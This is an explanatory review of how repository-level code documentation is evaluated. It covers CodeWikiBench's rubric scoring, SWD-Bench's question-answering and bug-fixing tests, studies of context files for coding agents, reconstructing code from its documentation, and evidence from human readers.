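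Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this study using documentation from a current model. A repeat would need a group that works without documentation and tasks that depend on facts that are hard to find in the code, such as which inputs a function accepts or which other parts of the program rely on it. Researchers could then check whether the descriptions that judges and people rate most highly also lead to more correct work.

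## Scoring repository documentation by what a reader can do with it

A programmer who wants to add a student discount to a cinema's booking system can learn what `ticket_price` returns from a description of that function. The programmer also needs to know which code checks student cards, which page shows the price and how refunds work. Accurate descriptions of every function might contain all of this, but the programmer would have to read hundreds of them and work out how the functions fit together.

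The code for a real feature is often spread across a project. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change that completed the functions for managing tags, which involved nine methods in six Java files. Summarizing a project by folder doesn't always help. In iTrust, a healthcare program, one folder holds 45 of the 137 files, and its summary became little more than a list of what the whole program does.

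Some benchmarks check whether a repository's documentation covers the subjects it should. Others give a reader a task and measure whether the documentation helps the reader complete it.

### CodeWiki: a checklist from the developers' documentation

The CodeWiki system divides a repository into modules, has agents document each module, and combines the results into overviews with diagrams. In *CodeWiki*, Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) tested it on their own benchmark, CodeWikiBench, which has seven open-source projects, each in a different main language, with between 86,000 and 1.4 million lines of code.

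1. Three language models read the project's official documentation, and each drafts a rubric. The rubric is a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific requirements at the bottom.
2. Hoang and colleagues merge the drafts into one rubric, with a weight for the importance of each item.
3. Three LLM judges search the generated documentation and mark each of the specific requirements as met or not met.
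4. A requirement's score is the share of judges who marked it as met. A broader subject's score is the weighted average of the items below it.

Suppose a subject has two requirements. All three judges accept the first, which has a weight of 3, and one judge accepts the second, which has a weight of 1. The subject's score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 1/3) / 4, or 83%.

The strongest competitor was DeepWiki, a commercial service:

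| Project | Main language | CodeWiki | DeepWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Python | 82.45% | 73.04% |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 71.96% | 68.51% |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 83.00% | 64.46% |
| ML-Agents | C# | 79.78% | 74.80% |
| Logstash | Java | 57.90% | 54.80% |
| Wazuh | C | 64.17% | 68.68% |
| Electron | C++ | 42.30% | 44.10% |
| Average | | 68.79% | 64.06% |

Without the Puppeteer project, CodeWiki's average lead shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.4, so the results are weak evidence that CodeWiki would do better on other repositories. Two open-source alternatives averaged only 50.05% and 47.13%.

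A high score means that the documentation covers the same subjects as the official documentation. A useful explanation adds nothing to the score if the official documentation lacks it. Hoang and colleagues do not describe any step that checks the documentation against the code, so a judge could accept a wrong explanation of the right subject. Rubric drafts by different models were about 70% similar in structure and 74% in meaning, but nobody has checked the rubrics thoroughly by hand.

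In a small pilot, a business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer each compared the two systems' documentation for three projects, without knowing which system had written which. They preferred CodeWiki in seven of the nine comparisons. If the systems were equally good, CodeWiki would do at least this well about 9% of the time.

CodeWiki had the higher rubric score on all three repositories in the pilot (OpenHands, Svelte and Puppeteer), so the pilot can't show whether people would agree with the judges where DeepWiki scored higher. Hoang and colleagues argue that people's preferences matched the size of CodeWiki's lead, but preferences split two to one on both Svelte, where the lead was 3 points, and Puppeteer, where it was 19.

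### SWD-Bench: answering questions from the documentation

SWD-Bench scores documentation on how well a language model, acting as a developer, can use it to answer questions. Wang, Hu and colleagues built the benchmark from 12 Python projects (*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, 2026).

1. They chose one version of each project and collected about 177,400 pull requests.
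2. They kept 4,170 that added features and that developers had reviewed and merged.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description of each feature, using the pull request, related issues and connected code. It covered what the feature is, why the developers wanted it and how it works, but left out file paths.
4. They turned each description into three questions.

The model first answers whether the project has the feature. In about half of the entries it does not, because developers added the feature after the chosen version. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the percentage of existing features that the model recognizes and the percentage of missing features that it reports as missing. A model that always answers yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its score is 50%. Wang, Hu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which on their scale is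 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

The second question is which files contain the feature. The F1 score is twice the number of correct files the model names, divided by the combined length of its list and the reference list. If the model names both correct files and one wrong one, it scores 4/5, or 80%. A stricter score is the number of correct files the model names divided by the number of different files in the two lists, which gives 2/3, or 67%.

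The third question gives the model the description with an average of seven or eight technical details blanked out for it to fill in. The score is the share of blanks it fills exactly. A looser version also accepts answers whose spelling is at least 80% similar to the correct one.

A search program splits the documentation into short passages and gives the model only those most similar to the question, up to a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

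Two annotators checked 100 entries and agreed closely. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues write that they focused on changes merged before the chosen version, which would leave no missing features, yet the benchmark includes some. The published statistics suggest that these features also appear in the second and third tasks. If so, those tasks require details that the documentation can't contain, and no generator could score 100%.

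### RepoAgent first, DeepWiki last

To save money, Wang, Hu and colleagues used a random sample of 480 entries. They compared four generators:

- RepoAgent maps the dependencies across a repository and uses them to describe each function and class.
- DocAgent also describes each function and class, but has an agent search for the relevant context.
- AutoDoc describes each file and folder.
- DeepWiki writes overviews of larger modules.

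They also tested the developers' own documentation, including comments and README files, and a baseline called Chat, which describes each function without any context. These are averages over the three text limits and the two models that answered the questions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Documentation | Feature exists (balanced accuracy) | Files (F1) | Details filled exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
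| RepoAgent | 64.9% | 68.3% | 28.1% |
| DocAgent | 58.2% | 64.7% | 26.7% |
| Human-written | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.2% |
| Chat | 56.6% | 62.2% | 25.6% |
| AutoDoc | 56.3% | 60.7% | 24.9% |
| DeepWiki | 54.1% | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| None | 48.7% | 30.3% | 18.4% |

All the documentation helped, but the models filled in little more than a quarter of the details even with RepoAgent's. Human-written documentation came close to DocAgent's and may have been at a disadvantage, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions and powered every generator except DeepWiki. The wording of those generators' documentation may therefore have matched the questions more closely.

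Chat's isolated descriptions beat both AutoDoc and DeepWiki on all three tasks. This is surprising for a benchmark of whole-repository documentation, but the design helps explain it. The average feature involves only two files, the questions ask for precise details, and the model sees only short passages, so an overview that helps a newcomer understand a project would earn little credit. SWD-Bench is therefore better at showing whether documentation helps readers look up details than whether it introduces a project well.

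Adding source code to RepoAgent's documentation improved the answers further, mainly on the first two questions. When half of the retrieved text was code and half was documentation, average balanced accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.6% and the F1 score for finding files rose from 68.3% to 76.8%, but the share of details filled in exactly rose by less than a percentage point. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that code and documentation complement each other, but they report no test with code alone, which might have done just as well. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which also asks questions about repositories, includes a code-only condition to separate the effect of code from that of documentation.

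### Two perfect grades, one useful document

One SWD-Bench question concerns how Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, draws diagrams of a project's packages when some imports exist only for type checking. The relevant functions are in several files and call one another.

An LLM judge gave both Chat's and RepoAgent's documentation 5 out of 5, but the answering model filled in all four blanks in the example with RepoAgent's documentation and none with Chat's. RepoAgent's documentation explained the special treatment of type-checking imports and named the type of link that the diagram uses, while Chat's contained only general descriptions. The judge lacked knowledge of the repository, so it could not detect that these facts were missing from Chat's text.

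The example shows that a judge can miss an important difference, but not how often this happens. Across the whole sample, the gap between RepoAgent and Chat on this task was only 2.5 points.

A later paper, *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives broader evidence that judge scores and task results can differ. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade documentation for 20 Python repositories. The judge assessed truthfulness by checking how many of the claims the code supported and how much of the text was relevant, and it rated the helpfulness of each section on a five-point scale.

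| Generator | Truthfulness (0 to 1) | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAgent | 0.850 | 0.449 |
| DocAgent | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| DeepWiki | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| CodeWiki | 0.653 | 0.708 |

GPT-5-mini powered all of these generators except DeepWiki. The truthfulness scores rank RepoAgent, DocAgent and DeepWiki in the same order as SWD-Bench does, but the helpfulness scores rank them in the reverse order. The reversal may partly reflect format, since RepoAgent's documentation had only 55.5% of the sections that Bae and colleagues required. The generators also document different units, from single functions to whole repositories. Still, anyone choosing among the three by helpfulness score would have rejected the one that did best on SWD-Bench's questions.

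### Five more issues solved

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether documentation helps an agent fix bugs. They gave SWE-agent 57 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, along with passages from each generator's documentation.

| Documentation supplied | Issues solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 57 | 43.86% |
| DeepWiki | 27 of 57 | 47.37% |
| AutoDoc | 28 of 57 | 49.12% |
| DocAgent | 28 of 57 | 49.12% |
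| RepoAgent | 30 of 57 | 52.63% |

The paper's abstract describes the best result as a 20% improvement, which means 30 issues solved instead of 25. Even if SWE-agent still solved all of the original 25, a standard paired test would give p = 0.06. If it failed on some of those and solved more new ones, the evidence is weaker.

The generators rank in the same order on the issues as on the questions, apart from a tie, and Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as support for their benchmark. But only three issues separate the best generator from the worst, a difference that could easily disappear if SWE-agent were run on the same issues again.

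The models that wrote the documentation and answered the questions date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published SWD-Bench results for the leading models of late 2026. The experiment with issues would also be much less informative today, because Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified and would probably fail only one or two of 57 issues even without the documentation.

### When the agent can read the code

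Newer experiments have mostly found no benefit from giving agents documentation of code they can already read. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) first hid the source file that an agent had to fix and asked the agent to write the whole file from scratch. On 11 files from SymPy, a Python mathematics library, the agent's code passed an average of 8% of the tests when the agent had only the issue, and 71% when it also had a detailed description of the file.

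The benefit of documentation disappeared once the agent could read the file. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 issues without documentation and 29 with a description of about 80 words. On a smaller set of 15 issues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine without documentation, eight with a short description and four with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog suggest that a complete description encourages an agent to rewrite a file when the file needs only a small change.

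They argue that their test could have detected a benefit, because notes from earlier tasks had helped in a separate run. But those notes raised the result only from 14 to 15 of 29 issues, which is too small a difference to show that they helped. The experiments are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three attempts at each. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without documentation and 55.6% when it could consult a wiki about the project. Codex's success rate fell from 58.8% to 52.9% with the wiki. The wikis were mostly machine-written. Neither change was statistically significant, and Khatri estimates that a study like this would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point difference reliably. By that estimate, SWD-Bench's 57 issues were also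 too few.

In a larger study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files, which are short guides to a repository written for agents. They ran four agents on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones. Machine-written context files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, but neither drop was significant. The files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. Overviews of the repository did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

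Files written by developers did significantly better than machine-written ones, though not significantly better than no file. This is plausibly because developers can record facts that the code doesn't contain. Arman and Molybog built an access-control program as an example. Its code applies the first rule that matches, but the intended behaviour is to apply rules by priority, with refusals taking precedence when priorities are equal.

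A weak model had to add a function that followed an intended rule missing from the existing code. It failed every time with the code alone and succeeded every time with a hand-written description of the rule. It also failed with documentation generated by OpenWiki, which accurately described what the existing code did. A generator that reads only the code can't be expected to supply a rule that isn't there. SWD-Bench is unlikely to detect this weakness because its questions are about features developers have already built.

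### Rebuilding the code from its documentation

Another way to score documentation is to delete some code, have a model rewrite it from the documentation, and run the original tests. This measures whether the documentation contains enough information to rewrite the code, without a judge or a reference text. Bae and colleagues did this for 564 functions. Models given documentation from the group's own generator, MemDocAgent, rewrote 46.1% of the functions correctly on the first attempt.

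Generated documentation sometimes scored higher than the developers' docstrings on this measure, but it isn't necessarily better for people, since developers usually intend a docstring as a short summary. Egashira and colleagues found that detail also matters in testing. An agent without access to the code caught far fewer planted faults when it worked from official documentation than when it worked from a detailed specification.

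Rebuilding whole files from descriptions is much harder. In a benchmark by Arman and Molybog, the rebuilt code passed an average of 32% of the original tests. Descriptions that were longer relative to the code did much better (a correlation of 0.88 over 11 files). Common causes of failure included missing imports and output messages that didn't match the original wording. OpenWiki's clear documentation scored zero on one file because it left out an internal function that the tests used.

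A programmer who only wants to use the code may prefer documentation that leaves that function out. Rebuilding is therefore a good test of documentation that has to replace the code, but it can reward detail that most human readers don't need.

### Usefulness to people

In SWD-Bench, language models answered the questions and attempted the bug-fixing tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence that documentation helps people. A search program can find one useful passage in a very long document, but a person may give up before finding it. Han and colleagues report that RepoAgent's description of a single function, `setup_logger`, is 1,434 tokens long, while CodeDoc's is 898. The graduate students in their study preferred CodeDoc's documentation overall.

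Some measures of usefulness don't involve a reader. Zhu and colleagues took 26 real changes to three projects and checked whether links in the documentation led to the methods that developers had changed. Using the three most relevant features for each change, RepoSummary's links led to 62.2% of those methods, but developers had changed only 30.1% of all the methods the links led to. A developer following the links would look at many irrelevant methods, and the experiment didn't measure whether this was still faster than searching the code.

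The best evidence from people concerns documentation for single functions. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) generated docstrings and rewrote them until a model could reproduce the function from the text. Developers rated these docstrings as more useful for understanding and editing code than the human-written originals, but took the same total time with either kind, about six and a half minutes. There appears to be no comparable experiment on documentation for a whole repository, where developers spend more of their time finding the right code and good documentation could save more of it.
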